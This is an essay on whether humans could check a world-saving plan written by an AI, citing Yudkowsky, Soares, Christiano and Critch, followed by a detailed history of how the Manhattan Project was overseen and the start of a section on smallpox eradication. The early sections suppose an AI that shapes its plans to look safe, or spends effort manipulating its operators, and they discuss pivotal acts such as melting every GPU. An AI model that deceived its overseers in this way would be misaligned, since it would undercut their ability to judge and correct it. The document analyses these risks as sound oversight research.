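# Have world-changing projects run on plans their overseers understood, and would that hold for AI?

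## What is the argument from history, and what does it answer?

The argument from history is a reply to the claim that any plan strong enough to end the danger from advanced AI would be too complex for humans to check. Its proponents point to world-changing projects that were first planned on paper. The Manhattan Project built the atomic bomb, a vaccination campaign wiped out smallpox, the Montreal Protocol phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and the nuclear nonproliferation regime limits how many states have nuclear weapons. They argue that in each case someone with authority read a plan, judged it and approved it.

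An overseer is a person or body with the power to approve, fund, change or stop a project, such as a president, a committee or a treaty conference. No overseer of a large project follows every technical detail, so the dispute would be trivial if understanding a plan required that. Here, a plan is understandable if its overseers can say what it aims to achieve, how its steps should achieve it, and what would show that it is failing.

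### The danger, and the act that would end it

The claim about AI comes mostly from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, particularly its founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares. Since 2017 MIRI has used the phrase "acute risk period" for the time when someone could build an AI that destroys or permanently disempowers humanity and nothing reliably prevents it. MIRI reached the idea by working backwards from a good long-term future. Humanity would need a stable stretch of time to settle hard questions about what it wants, and it can't have that while any careless developer could build such an AI, so the acute risk period has to end first.

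If a laboratory builds a safe AI and only sells it, a less careful competitor can still build an unsafe one six months later. In a long written debate in September 2021 with Richard Ngo, a more hopeful AI researcher, Yudkowsky estimated how much time there would be to prevent this. He thought that, in the best case, only a very few actors would have AGI, meaning AI with general abilities at or above the human level, for three months to two years. During that time, one of them would have to do something that stopped all the others.

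That something is a pivotal act, an action that ends the acute risk period, for example by making it impossible for anyone to build such an AI. Yudkowsky's usual example is a swarm of self-replicating nanomachines that melts every GPU, the kind of chip on which developers train AI. He does not propose doing this, because he thinks it would be needlessly hard to do safely. He uses the example to convey how much power a pivotal act takes and how far any such act lies outside what is politically acceptable.

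The term "pivotal act" originally had a broader meaning. *“Pivotal Acts” means something specific*, a post criticizing loose usage, cites the original definition, which covered any action that will "make a large positive difference a billion years later". According to the post, most people picked up the phrase from context around 2021 and never read the definition. The dispute about checking concerns the narrower sense, because acts in that sense require enormous power.

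### Why a human reader might not be able to check the plan

Yudkowsky's best-known statement of the claim is point 30 of "AGI Ruin" (2022), a list of 43 reasons to expect AI to kill everyone. He argues that if humans need an AI to perform a pivotal act because they can't perform one themselves, the AI must know something they don't. At the least, it must know that a certain sequence of actions leads to the world they want. Without that knowledge, humans can't work out everything the sequence will do. If they could, the AI would be weaker than they are in that domain and would not have found the act they were missing. He concludes that no AI output is both checkable by humans and strong enough to save the world.

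Elsewhere in the list, he illustrates this with a thirteenth-century engineer who is shown the correct design of an air conditioner. The engineer still wouldn't understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on physical laws that nobody knew at the time.

A second worry is that a capable enough AI can choose what it writes for its effect on readers, so a plan might look fine because the AI wrote it to look that way. A thirteenth-century engineer's honest drawing at least doesn't carry that risk.

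In the 2021 debate, Ngo suggested having the AI only write plans, which people would then carry out. Yudkowsky replied that routing the output through people changes little. He saw no obvious difference between an AI sending its DNA sequences for nanomachines to a laboratory itself and a human retyping them into an email. He then asked why humans hadn't already made the plan if they could follow it. If it was hard to invent, he argued, the AI had to reason through many dangerous matters to find it, and if it was easy, it probably isn't strong enough. He joked that he could write a perfectly safe one-line program that prints an instruction telling Ngo to save the world.

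Ngo also suggested training an AI to give only short, broad descriptions of plans, so that it would spend perhaps 99% of its effort on the problem and 1% on manipulating the people who carry out the plan. Yudkowsky answered that a system that designs nanomachines is lethal even if it spends only 1% of its thinking on killing its operators.

Yudkowsky himself points out a gap in this dilemma, since an answer can be hard to find but easy to check. In the same debate, he imagined that aliens would hand over a safe superintelligence in exchange for a machine-readable proof of the ABC conjecture, a famous problem in number theory. He agreed that humanity would then have a plausible way to survive. An AI could search through a huge number of possible proofs, and a simple program could then confirm the result line by line. People would have to trust the checker, but they wouldn't have to follow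 the proof. He denied that "help us solve alignment" (the problem of making an AI reliably do what its makers intend) resembles this. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how far a world-saving plan resembles a mathematical proof, and how far it resembles a string of DNA.

Soares asks people to imagine that they are about to switch on an AGI and are at least 50% confident that it will end the acute risk period well. They might be confident because they have read its plan and found it good, which he calls output evaluation. They might instead understand how it thinks, or have watched it succeed at many similar tasks. He considers all three grounds inadequate at present and thinks that relying heavily on output evaluation is doomed.

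To illustrate the first, Soares supposes that the plan is an enormous string of bits that will drive the AI's outputs. Experts decode it and find instructions for making long strands of DNA, which supposedly code for a protein factory, which supposedly builds a general-purpose nanofactory. The experts might confirm some of that, but they would struggle to confirm the part that matters, which is that the string does nothing else.

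The other reason concerns plans that look readable. A real plan, Soares says, is more like a tree than a story. Suppose the AI proposes to build a laboratory, run experiments, think about the results, and go on experimenting until it can build nanomachines that do some good pivotal act. Any official could follow that summary. But almost every important decision comes later, on branches that depend on results nobody has yet. An overseer who approves the summary is therefore trusting the AI's future judgment, including its idea of what "good" means.

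The two examples don't carry equal weight against history. The DNA string matters only if the rescue runs through some technology that humans can't follow; a treaty contains no DNA. The tree is much more awkward, because human projects are trees too. Nobody who approved a bomb programme or a vaccination campaign had all the later decisions in front of them. If their approval still deserves to count as informed, it has to be because they could look again at each branch, ask for new papers, change the leadership or cut off the money. Whether overseers really did so is a factual question, and the record can settle it. (The engineer Eric Drexler's "open agency" model, in which separate AI systems propose, criticise and carry out plans, tries to keep that power in human hands.)

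Soares acknowledges that his argument assumes early AGI will appear in a world where it could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else. He admits that he can't picture the slower, smoother transition that many of his colleagues expect. A slower transition would give people more points at which to reassess.

### The reply in four steps

No single text seems to make the whole argument from history. Reconstructed from parts that different people hold, it runs like this:

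1. The Manhattan Project, smallpox eradication, the Montreal Protocol and the nuclear nonproliferation regime transformed the world.
2. Their overseers understood the plans.
3. Ending the acute risk period is a task of the same kind.
4. So a plan strong enough to end it need not exceed what humans can check.

The published view closest to the conclusion comes from researchers at Google DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory. In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*, eight members of its alignment team, speaking for themselves and not for the company, responded to each point on Yudkowsky's list. One mostly agreed that a pivotal act is needed but objected to the suggestion of a single fast move when "an understandable human-timescale strategy is probably enough". Another thought that humans could end the acute risk period without an AGI.

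The eight DeepMind researchers split on point 30. One rejected it because checking is easier than inventing, and another because of the pivotal-act framing. Yet the group largely accepted a related point, that a powerful AI will search through options humans can't foresee. So the objection is that, even if people can't follow everything an AI comes up with, saving the world may not have to depend on the parts they can't follow. Two of the questions the researchers listed as central to their disagreements apply directly to this dispute: how powerful does a plan need to be to save the world, and is global cooperation so difficult that an AGI would have to deploy powerful new technology to make it work?

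Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, gives the fullest case for checking. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a point-by-point answer to "AGI Ruin", he calls Yudkowsky's claim about checking "probably wrong and clearly overconfident", because in virtually every field of research and development it is much easier to verify a result than to produce one. This is hard to dispute as a rule about R&D, but it is less clear how far it applies to plans with irreversible effects. Engineers usually check a design by building it and seeing whether it breaks, while an overseer has to judge such a plan before that test is available. Christiano grants in the same list that humanity normally solves technical problems by trying things and seeing them fail, and that with AI it will have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning for some of the biggest questions.

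But Christiano doesn't think everything depends on one plan. He argues that well-behaved AI systems could reduce the danger in several ordinary ways: by speeding up alignment research, producing convincing demonstrations of the risk, and using up the opportunities that a hostile AI would otherwise exploit to grow. He adds that if Yudkowsky wants governments to restrict powerful computers, persuading them is more promising than overpowering them. A laboratory with enough force to impose such a policy could impose anything else too, and existing states would rightly treat it as a threat to their survival.

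His expectations for persuasion are mixed. He says that a policy change this large would be an unusual success by historical standards, though still more likely than humanity's survival is by Yudkowsky's estimate. He also lists "don't build powerful AI systems" as a difficult policy problem that requires a kind of coordination between states that has often failed, even when the stakes were unambiguous and the temptation to cheat was much smaller. Anyone who cites four successes should also consider those failures.

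The third step, the claim that ending the acute risk period is the same kind of task as these projects, has the fewest outright defenders. The policy research organisation RAND opened its series *What Is AI Like?* by comparing earlier ways of governing technology. It concluded that none is a perfect analogue for AI, though each has important lessons, and it pointed out the differences between governing physical and non-physical things. That earlier cases offer lessons is a much weaker claim than that the task is of the same kind. A defender of Yudkowsky would go further and say that AGI is new, with its own causes and effects, so rules of thumb from older crises tell us little about it.

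Even if every step of the argument holds, it can't show that people would see through a plan like the one in point 30, which an AI writes because humans couldn't, possibly while trying to mislead them. Humans wrote all four of the historical plans, and more examples of well-understood human projects wouldn't help. The argument could still answer the demand for superhuman plans by showing that humanity might not need one.

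### One actor or many

Most of the precedents also needed more people to take part than a pivotal act would. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, named this difference in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* (2022). A pivotal outcome is a change large enough to put humanity on a safer path. It comes about through a pivotal act if one company, person or AI system achieves it alone, and through a pivotal process if many states and institutions each carry out a part.

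Critch's example is an "AI immune system", which combines a far more secure internet with a network of devices that use electromagnetic pulses to physically shut down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. A single institution that imposed this on the world would be committing a pivotal act. Several states and companies could instead design the devices, install them in their own territories and secure their own networks. He thinks this is safer, since the world changes piece by piece. He also thinks it is easier, because a laboratory known to be planning to burn everyone's GPUs frightens its rivals into racing to get there first, and has to hire people willing to violate other people's property and borders. Critch claims that the distributed process is the better one to attempt, but does not predict that humanity will manage it.

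Yudkowsky's reply under the post bears on what it takes to understand a plan. He asked how secure "way more secure" is, who would monitor every computer in the world, and what would happen to a country that refused. He wrote that things sound less frightening when they are vague, and that nobody can tell whether Critch has a less frightening proposal until he makes a less vague one. Other readers objected that a system for detecting rogue AI would have to be large and complicated, so a clever AI could probably hack it, and that it would sometimes raise false alarms. They also asked whether devices in the United States would fire at a suspect computer in China.

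Critch said plainly that the example needed far more detail, so none of this refutes him. It does show how easily a plan can seem understandable. The paragraph describing the AI immune system was easy to follow, but it didn't give anyone enough to approve the plan responsibly. The plan fails the definition above because no overseer could have said how its steps would produce the result. The same test has to apply to the historical projects. The Montreal Protocol and the nonproliferation regime look like pivotal processes, with many governments each doing a share, but it is fair to ask whether those governments had more to go on than a short, appealing description.

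Yudkowsky and Soares, two of the people most doubtful that humans could check a world-saving plan, now put their hopes in one that humans would write, debate and sign, and they cite the history of regulation to show that it can be done. In 2021 Yudkowsky saw no pivotal act that people could carry out without superintelligence, telling Ngo that "no such human-doable act apparently exists". The pair have since published a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that argues for stopping. On its website, under the heading *Can a technology really be stopped?*, they cite nuclear fission as the classic example of a regulated technology, since private companies may not enrich uranium without government oversight, however useful the cheap energy would be. They also cite drugs, housing, television and the licensing of hair stylists to show that society can regulate, though they believe it regulates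 most of these far too heavily. MIRI (2025) says that the world needs to stop the race to superintelligence and that this will take international coordination. MIRI's *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* favours building the technical and legal means for a worldwide halt, which it calls an "Off Switch".

Strictly speaking, there is no contradiction, because point 30 covers only acts that people can't already perform, and governments could impose a ban if they chose. "AGI Ruin" did argue that refusing to build AGI only buys time, because chips are everywhere and algorithms keep improving. But Yudkowsky made an exception for a complete worldwide halt to progress in both hardware and software, which is roughly what MIRI now wants. Still, if both sides now accept that the best available plan is one that humans can read, they no longer disagree much about whether such a plan can exist. The remaining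 disagreement is about whether it would be enough, and whether states would adopt it and keep to it.

Yudkowsky and Soares also draw a narrower conclusion from history than the four-step argument requires. Uranium controls show that governments can hold a technology back, but not that the officials who set up the controls knew how the controls would work.

### What to ask of each project

It is easy to believe that the overseers of a famous success understood it. Everyone understands it now, and the people involved wrote memoirs. Four questions make the belief testable:

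1. Who approved the plan, and on what papers?
2. Did they understand how it would produce the result?
3. What did they get wrong?
4. How did they find the error and correct it?

The question about papers is how much of the eventual project was in the memorandum, budget or draft text under consideration on the day of the decision. Using only those documents avoids hindsight. The question about understanding uses the definition given earlier, so an overseer who understood the goal but took the mechanism on faith only partly passes.

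Asking about errors matters because a project can succeed even when its plan fails. If the approved method didn't work and somebody in the field found a better one, the project's success is poor evidence that the overseers had checked the plan well, though it may be good evidence that they noticed and allowed the change. The comparison with AI is weakest here. Yudkowsky holds that the first serious failure with a dangerous enough AI kills everyone, which leaves nobody to correct it. Christiano agrees that there will be a first critical try, but thinks people can learn a lot from smaller failures beforehand. A historical project that succeeded only after its plan had failed at full scale would support Yudkowsky's side, while one whose overseers caught the mistake in a trial would support Christiano's.

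The word "verification" causes needless confusion throughout this debate because it is used in two senses. When Christiano says that verification is easier than generation, he means plan checking, in which humans judge whether a plan will work and is safe before they approve it. When Yudkowsky and Soares write that the scope of an AI ban would depend on the available "verification mechanisms", they mean compliance verification, which is using inspection, monitoring or intelligence to find out whether the parties to an agreement are keeping it.

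Overseers can understand a plan without being able to check that it is being followed, and the reverse is also possible. Any minister can understand the rule "Nobody may train an AI more powerful than today's", but even the best inspectors might be unable to enforce it. In Soares's example, inspectors could confirm that a laboratory had synthesised exactly the DNA in the AI's instructions without anyone knowing what the DNA was for.

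For treaties, though, the two are connected. An agreement that depends on catching cheats works only if inspectors can catch them, so a government that wants to check the plan has to assess the inspections before it signs. The quality of the inspections also affects how much the agreement has to ban. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that a ban could allow a wider range of harmless AI work if there were better ways to confirm that nobody is developing dangerous AI.

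## Did the officials who approved the Manhattan Project understand it?

About half a dozen men approved the American project to build an atomic bomb, and many of the papers they read survive. These papers show that the men understood the weapon better than one might expect of politicians and generals, but they understood its consequences much less well.

### The papers

Natural uranium is nearly all uranium-238, with about 0.7% of a lighter form, uranium-235. When a neutron strikes an atom of uranium-235, the atom can split, releasing energy and more neutrons, which can split other atoms in a chain reaction. Frisch and Peierls (1940), two refugee physicists in Britain, told British officials in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940* that a lump of pure uranium-235 is harmless below a certain critical size and explodes above it. A bomb could therefore consist of two harmless pieces and a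 device that drives them together. They estimated that the critical size was about a pound and that the explosion would release as much energy as 1,000 tons of dynamite.

Frisch and Peierls also warned that wind would carry radioactive material for miles, so the bomb would probably kill large numbers of civilians, which they thought might make it unsuitable for Britain to use. They admitted that their estimate of the critical size, about a pound, rested on unconfirmed theory, and they proposed testing it by separating a little uranium-235 and measuring it. An official with no physics could learn from these few pages what the bomb was for, how it would work and what would show that the idea was wrong, which is enough to meet the definition of an understandable plan. That figure of a pound was nevertheless too small by a factor of about thirty, judging by American estimates from late 1942.

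The British government set up a committee, code-named MAUD, to examine the idea. Its members started "with more skepticism than belief", but by the summer of 1941 they were recommending work on a bomb at the highest priority (MAUD Committee, 1941). The bomb would contain 25 pounds of uranium-235 and do as much damage as 1,800 tons of TNT. To illustrate the scale, the committee described the 1917 explosion of a munitions ship at Halifax, Nova Scotia, which destroyed almost everything within three-quarters of a mile. A £5 million plant would make enough material for three bombs a month, with the first ready by the end of 1943. The committee also warned that nobody could test the main principle on a small scale, because a lump of uranium-235 below the critical size would not explode.

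Lyman Briggs, who ran the American uranium committee, filed the British report without showing it to his scientists. According to *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (Ord, 2022), they learned of the British results only after Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to America to ask why nobody had replied.

A committee of the National Academy of Sciences (1941) then made its own estimate, and its members were much franker about their ignorance. They thought a bomb would need somewhere between 2 and 100 kilograms of uranium-235. The range was so wide because of a simple formula. The critical radius is roughly

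R = k√(l_t × l_f)

where l_t is the average distance a neutron travels between collisions, l_f is the average distance it travels before splitting an atom, and k is a number close to one. Nobody had measured well how readily fast neutrons split uranium-235, and the plausible values differed by a factor of six. Since mass grows with the cube of the radius, that alone changes the mass of the bomb more than twentyfold. The committee expected a separation plant to cost $50 million to $100 million and the bombs to take three or four years.

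### Who read them

Vannevar Bush, an engineer who directed the government's wartime research, took these findings to the White House. On 9 October 1941 he described the British work to President Franklin Roosevelt and Vice President Henry Wallace. The physicist Cameron Reed reports that two historians of the project, Hewlett and Anderson, date the fundamental decision to that meeting. Roosevelt limited all discussion of policy to himself, Bush, Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson, the army chief of staff George Marshall, and Bush's deputy James Conant.

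The officials supervised the project lightly. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the government's 1945 account of the project, records that Marshall and Conant were absent when the group met on 16 December 1941 to approve Bush's plans. According to the online history *The Manhattan Project*, Bush sent the Academy's findings to Roosevelt in late November, and Roosevelt replied with a handwritten note in January.

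In March 1942, Bush reported that the explosive looked more powerful than he had thought and that a bomb would need less of it (Bush, 1942, *Bush’s Letter to Roosevelt*). Roosevelt answered two days later in four sentences (Roosevelt, 1942, *Roosevelt's Memo to Bush*). He wanted speed and "absolute secrecy", asked no technical questions, and sent the report back for Bush to keep.

The fullest paper was *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs* (Bush, 1942), which came at the end of the year. In it, Bush asked Wallace, Stimson and Marshall to approve full-scale construction at a cost of about $400 million. All three did, and the request went on to Roosevelt.

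Officials didn't ask Congress to approve the project at the start. Bush told Roosevelt in a letter that defending the budget before an appropriations committee would be "ruinous to the essential secrecy" (quoted by the historian Alex Wellerstein in *We Don’t Need Another Manhattan Project*, 2013). The early money came from funds that the president could spend at his discretion. Officials turned away inquisitive members of Congress, including Senator Harry Truman. Later they told a few politicians about the project, mainly so that those politicians would let the spending pass and keep their colleagues quiet. Most of the project's workers never knew what they were making.

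Truman, who would decide whether to use the bomb, had played no part in approving it. Even as vice president, he was not among the officials briefed on the project. He became president on 12 April 1945, when Roosevelt died. Eleven days later Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the project, summarised the almost finished weapon in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (Groves, 1945).

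### A plan that allowed for ignorance

A reader of Bush's December report could follow the plan without any equations. The project would make two explosives, uranium-235 and plutonium. Uranium-235 is chemically identical to uranium-238, so the two can be separated only by their tiny difference in weight. Plutonium was a new element that forms when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons inside a nuclear reactor, then called a pile. Ordinary chemistry can extract it from the uranium, which is far easier than separating the two kinds of uranium. But nobody had enough plutonium to be sure that it would explode, and Bush told his readers so. The physicists put the odds for uranium-235 at 95% or better.

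The MAUD Committee had backed a single separation method, gaseous diffusion, in which uranium gas seeps through very fine mesh and the lighter molecules get through slightly faster. Bush wanted three production methods at once:

- a diffusion plant for $150 million;
- plutonium piles for $100 million;
- a small electromagnetic plant for $10 million, which would use magnets to sort uranium atoms by weight.

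He had just cut work on the centrifuge back to laboratory research.

A panel of industrial engineers had reviewed these choices in November. They thought diffusion had the best overall chance and that piles might succeed first. They doubted that the electromagnetic method was practical, because producing a kilogram a day would take at least 22,000 separate units. Bush nonetheless kept all three, explaining that he had hoped in June to narrow four methods to one or two within six months, but that it did not yet seem safe to go below three.

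Conant had given the reasoning earlier in 1942. According to the Nuclear Museum, he recommended all four methods out of despair at the lack of consensus among the scientists. He argued that if the bomb could decide the war, a three-month delay might be fatal.

This made the plan much easier to oversee. Roosevelt didn't have to know whether mesh or magnets would separate uranium better. He only had to see that the experts didn't know either, and that paying for every method would cost more but save time, which is a tradeoff a politician can judge.

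Funding several separation methods without knowing which would work proved to be a good decision. The electromagnetic plant, the engineers' least favourite, eventually took about a quarter of the budget and worked well. Late in the war the project's managers also realised that each method was most efficient at a different level of purity, so they ran the plants in series, starting with thermal diffusion, which they had only recently taken up.

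### Forecast and outcome

| Forecast | Material per bomb | Explosive effect | Cost | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frisch and Peierls, March 1940 | Critical size about 1 lb | 1,000 tons of dynamite | "Not prohibitive" | None given |
| MAUD Committee, 1941 | 25 lb (11 kg) | 1,800 tons of TNT, in damage done | £5 million ($20 million) for the plant | End of 1943 |
| National Academy of Sciences, November 1941 | 2–100 kg | 30 tons of TNT per kg, in damage done | $50–100 million for the plant, about $30 million for the rest | Three or four years |
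| Bush's report, December 1942 | 25 kg | 12,500 tons of TNT | $400 million for everything | "Good chance" by mid-1945 |
| Outcome: the Hiroshima bomb | 64 kg, 80% of it uranium-235 | About 13,000 tons of TNT | $1.83 billion for everything | August 1945 |

The MAUD Committee's cost forecasts were far too low. Ord calculates that the American uranium plants cost more than 40 times what the committee had predicted. Operating them cost about $97 million per bomb, roughly 70 times the forecast. The error in operating cost may be even larger, because Ord assumes that the committee's plant would make ten bombs a year, whereas the committee promised three a month in the summary of its report. Spreading its predicted running costs over that many bombs would make the forecast wrong by a factor of about 250.

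The committee predicted the size of the explosion more accurately. Ord puts its forecast at the energy of 3,600 tons of TNT, half of which it counted as useful damage. The Hiroshima bomb released about four times the forecast energy. By December 1942 Bush's figure was almost exactly right, though with some luck, since the bomb contained much more uranium than he expected.

The project cost four and a half times what Bush had budgeted, though he had warned his readers that nobody could estimate the total "even approximately". At its peak in 1944 it consumed about 0.4% of American GDP, and in June of that year it employed roughly 125,000 people, or almost one American in a thousand. Its total cost, however, equaled only nine days of the country's war spending.

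This helps explain why such a large error did so little harm. The overseers cared more about the date than the cost, and Bush missed his date by only a few weeks. A peacetime legislature might well have cancelled a project that overran like this. Wellerstein points out that secrecy hid the overrun, so nobody outside the circle could object.

### The design that failed

The biggest technical surprise concerned the plutonium bomb. The scientists had planned to use a gun design for both uranium and plutonium, firing one piece of the material down a barrel into another. In a gun design, a stray neutron may start the chain reaction before the pieces have fully come together. The bomb then blows itself apart in a weak explosion, which physicists call a fizzle.

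The early papers discussed this danger only for uranium. Frisch and Peierls guessed that one bomb in 100 might fail this way. The Academy committee calculated that, on its more cautious assumption, the parts of a 7-kilogram uranium bomb had to come together within about 0.0002 seconds.

Unlike uranium, plutonium could not be used in a gun-type bomb. In a reactor, some of the plutonium-239 absorbs another neutron and becomes plutonium-240, an impurity that is practically impossible to remove. Plutonium-240 emits neutrons on its own, and no gun could bring the pieces of plutonium together fast enough to keep those neutrons from starting the chain reaction too early.

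The scientists replaced the gun with implosion, in which explosives surround a ball of plutonium and crush it from every side at once. The explosives have to act as lenses, bending the blast so it arrives evenly, and a device at the centre has to start the reaction at the right moment. Ord thinks the bomb probably wouldn't have been ready in time without John von Neumann, Edward Teller and George Kistiakowsky. The MAUD Committee had allowed one to two months to work out how to fire its uranium gun.

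So half of the project succeeded with a design that was not in the plan its overseers had approved. The scientists found the problem before they had built a plutonium bomb. By then they had already been considering implosion, and they had the money to pursue it. They tested an implosion bomb in the New Mexico desert before anyone dropped one. This fits Christiano's expectation that people can catch a fatal flaw in trials, although in this case the scientists caught it rather than the officials above them.

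Ord observes that checking the plan more carefully could have made it worse. If someone had foreseen the problem at the beginning, the Americans might have given up on plutonium, which later proved the cheaper and more productive route.

Other mistakes came to light because a second team was working on the same problem. For two years the Americans assumed that a bomb should use slow neutrons, which would have produced a fizzle, until the British told them otherwise. The British had wrongly ruled out graphite as a material for reactors, and the Americans corrected them. German physicists made the same mistake about graphite, but had nobody to correct them.

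In light of this, Bush seems unwise to have proposed, in his December report, sharing nothing with the British about research at the secret bomb-design laboratory. He argued that this would make secrecy easier to keep, but British scientists joined the laboratory, Los Alamos, in 1943 anyway.

### The calculation nobody outside checked

The project could not learn from failure about whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the air or the oceans. In the summer of 1942 Teller was studying a possible hydrogen bomb with a group led by Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who later directed Los Alamos. Teller noticed that a nuclear explosion would be hotter than anything that had ever occurred on Earth. The heat might make the nitrogen in the air or the hydrogen in the oceans fuse, and the reaction might then spread around the world.

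Oppenheimer took the idea seriously and told his superior, Arthur Compton. Compton later recalled thinking it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to run such a risk. The group immediately did more calculations, which convinced Teller and the others that a runaway reaction was impossible. It had looked possible only because Teller had made very cautious assumptions.

They were right, but nobody outside the project reviewed the calculations, and the people doing them badly wanted the bomb to go ahead. Ord argues that a handful of scientists from one country should not have made this decision for everyone. He suggests that even under wartime secrecy, the project could have asked a second group to redo the calculations independently and a "red team" to make the strongest case for stopping.

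He cites the Castle Bravo test of 1954 to show how wrong such experts can be. American scientists expected this hydrogen bomb to yield 5 megatons. Its fuel contained two forms of lithium, and they assumed that only lithium-6 would contribute to the explosion, but lithium-7 contributed even more. The bomb exploded with three times the predicted force, more than 1,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb, and contaminated a much larger area than planned.

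The Castle Bravo forecast left out an entire reaction, and a safety margin doesn't help if it was calculated without the reaction that matters. The comparison with the 1942 calculations isn't quite fair, because forecasting a yield requires an accurate number, while ruling out a runaway reaction requires only a wide enough safety margin, which can survive a threefold error. Ord concludes that the chance of a major error in the 1942 calculations should have been below 1%, but he isn't confident that it was.

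It is unclear whether any American overseer knew about the question. Ord traces the warning only as far up as Compton. In his December report, Bush did mention a very slight chance of "complete destruction of life within a large area", but he was discussing the plutonium plants and arguing that the government should cover the contractors' liability.

Hitler did hear about a similar danger. His armaments minister, Albert Speer, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg couldn't say for certain that a chain reaction would stay under control. Speer said Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the thought of turning the Earth into a glowing star.

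This is the episode in the project's history most relevant to Yudkowsky's argument. The first error would have ended humanity, and careful reasoning in advance was the only protection. Humanity survived mostly because of how nitrogen behaves, so the episode is poor evidence that the overseers had a reliable way to check.

### What the bomb would lead to

The project began out of fear that Germany might build an atomic bomb. Frisch and Peierls argued that no shelter could protect people against such a bomb, so Britain needed one of its own to deter Hitler. They also suggested ways to find out whether the Germans were building one, such as tracking their uranium purchases. In March 1942 Bush told Roosevelt that he had no idea how far the enemy had got and had taken "no definite steps toward finding out". That December he thought the Germans might be as much as a year ahead.

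Germany had in fact decided against a full bomb programme in June 1942, according to *Are you really in a race?*, an essay on arms races that began by mistake. It argues that the Manhattan Project mainly brought nuclear weapons into the world sooner, perhaps by a decade, though that figure is a guess. Ord is more forgiving and thinks the race was reasonable given what people knew, but he finds it strange that the Allies spied so little on the German programme.

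The purpose of the project also changed. Wellerstein describes how a weapon meant to deter Germany became one that everybody assumed the United States would use, and then one to use against Japan, which had no bomb to deter. The change drew little debate. Bush had already told the scientists not to discuss policy, and a petition urging restraint, which 70 of them signed in July 1945, never reached Truman.

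In December 1942, Bush told his fellow overseers that nuclear power plants would produce bomb material as a by-product, and that this raised questions of "the greatest gravity" about relations between countries after the war. He said nobody had addressed these questions, and that it would be easier to do so during the war than afterwards. He recommended that the president give instructions "at the appropriate time".

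The Danish physicist Niels Bohr made the best-known attempt to answer those questions in 1944. He proposed telling the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it and making the Soviets partners, hoping to avoid an arms race. By Ord's account, he won over Roosevelt, who sent him to persuade Winston Churchill, but Churchill rejected the idea out of hand. The United States did not offer international control until 1946, with the Baruch Plan.

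Churchill was protecting a secret that Moscow already had. John Cairncross, a Soviet spy working as private secretary to a British minister, gave Moscow a summary of the MAUD report in September 1941, about when American scientists first saw the British results and three and a half years before Truman heard about the bomb. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, later described the implosion design to the Soviets in detail. By one Soviet estimate, the spies delivered about 10,000 typed pages.

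Attempts to keep the project secret also revealed information about it. The Soviets guessed in 1940 that the Americans were working on a bomb because the names of leading physicists had vanished from scientific journals. The US government released its official account of the project three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, then removed a sentence about a problem in running reactors from the second release. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and learned from the deletion that the problem was important.

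The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. The Americans had expected the Soviets to take a decade. Ord reports estimates that espionage saved them one or two years, which implies they would have had a bomb in the early 1950s without it. Wellerstein thinks American policy rested on the false beliefs that there was a single atomic "secret" to protect and that the American monopoly would last.

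It's hard to know whether Bohr's plan would have worked, since Stalin might have taken the information and raced anyway. But Roosevelt's circle never examined the alternatives nearly as carefully as it examined how to separate uranium. It had commissioned detailed reviews of production methods, including their costs and odds of success, but had nothing comparable on what would happen once a rival also had the bomb. In that sense, the overseers understood the engineering but had hardly any understanding of what the bomb would mean for the world.

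### Why two critiques reject the project as a model

Wellerstein objects that people who call for "a new Manhattan Project" to cure a disease or develop a technology usually mean only a big government investment. The real project escaped democratic control, went far over budget and drifted from its purpose. It was kept secret from Congress, yet Stalin learned of it. Wellerstein would accept another one only to meet a danger as grave as a Nazi bomb had seemed. Someone who believes that AI could kill everyone will think AI meets that condition, but would still have to explain how a new project would avoid the problems of the first.

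Two of the differences that Martin and Halina identify in *Five Ways AI Is Not Like the Manhattan Project* concern the task. Physicists had worked out the basic science before the project began, and the goal was so specific that everybody at the first test could see it had succeeded. AI researchers have no comparable theory of intelligence and don't agree on what would count as general intelligence. The other three differences concern wartime conditions, which allowed the government to gather the world's experts in one place, spend without limit, and count on the fear of Hitler to keep everyone working.

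Their point about money is out of date. They estimated that the project cost about $30 billion in today's terms and thought no AI effort came close, but the largest technology companies now each spend more than that on AI in a year. Their point about theory has held up better. Frisch and Peierls could explain the bomb in a few pages, five years before anyone built one, because they knew why it would explode, whereas AI developers often learn what a system can do only after training it.

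Martin and Halina also see one similarity between the Manhattan Project and AI, which is that building the technology is only half of success. The Manhattan scientists foresaw the arms race, but the project had no effective way to act on their warnings. Martin and Halina expect AI researchers to have just as little say over how governments use what they build.

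## Did smallpox eradication follow the plan its backers approved?

Smallpox killed an estimated 1.5 to 2 million people in 1967, the year the World Health Organization (WHO) began an intensified campaign to wipe it out. The disease had stopped spreading by the end of 1977. The campaign followed its approved plan only in part. Governments had agreed in 1966 to vaccinate most people in every affected country and to track down outbreaks. Vaccination alone wasn't enough in the most crowded parts of Asia, and field staff finally stopped the disease by tracking outbreaks in ways nobody had worked out when the governments voted.

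The fullest account is *Smallpox and Its Eradication*, the official history that Frank Fenner and four colleagues wrote for the WHO in 1988. Two of them, Donald Henderson and Isao Arita, had helped write the 1966 plan and then ran the campaign. They had good reason to flatter the plan, which makes their sharp criticism of it more credible. Their complaints about their superiors at the WHO deserve a little more caution.

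### An easy disease to plan against

A health minister with no training in epidemiology could see why smallpox made a good target. The virus infected only humans, so no animal could bring it back, and people who survived it were immune for life. Patients passed it on only once they had a rash, which any villager could recognise, and usually only to people in close contact with them. One case took 10 to 14 days to give rise to the next. A single dose of vaccine protected people for at least ten years, and freeze-dried vaccine survived tropical heat. *Lessons and Benefits*, the last chapter of the history, calls this combination unique among human infections.

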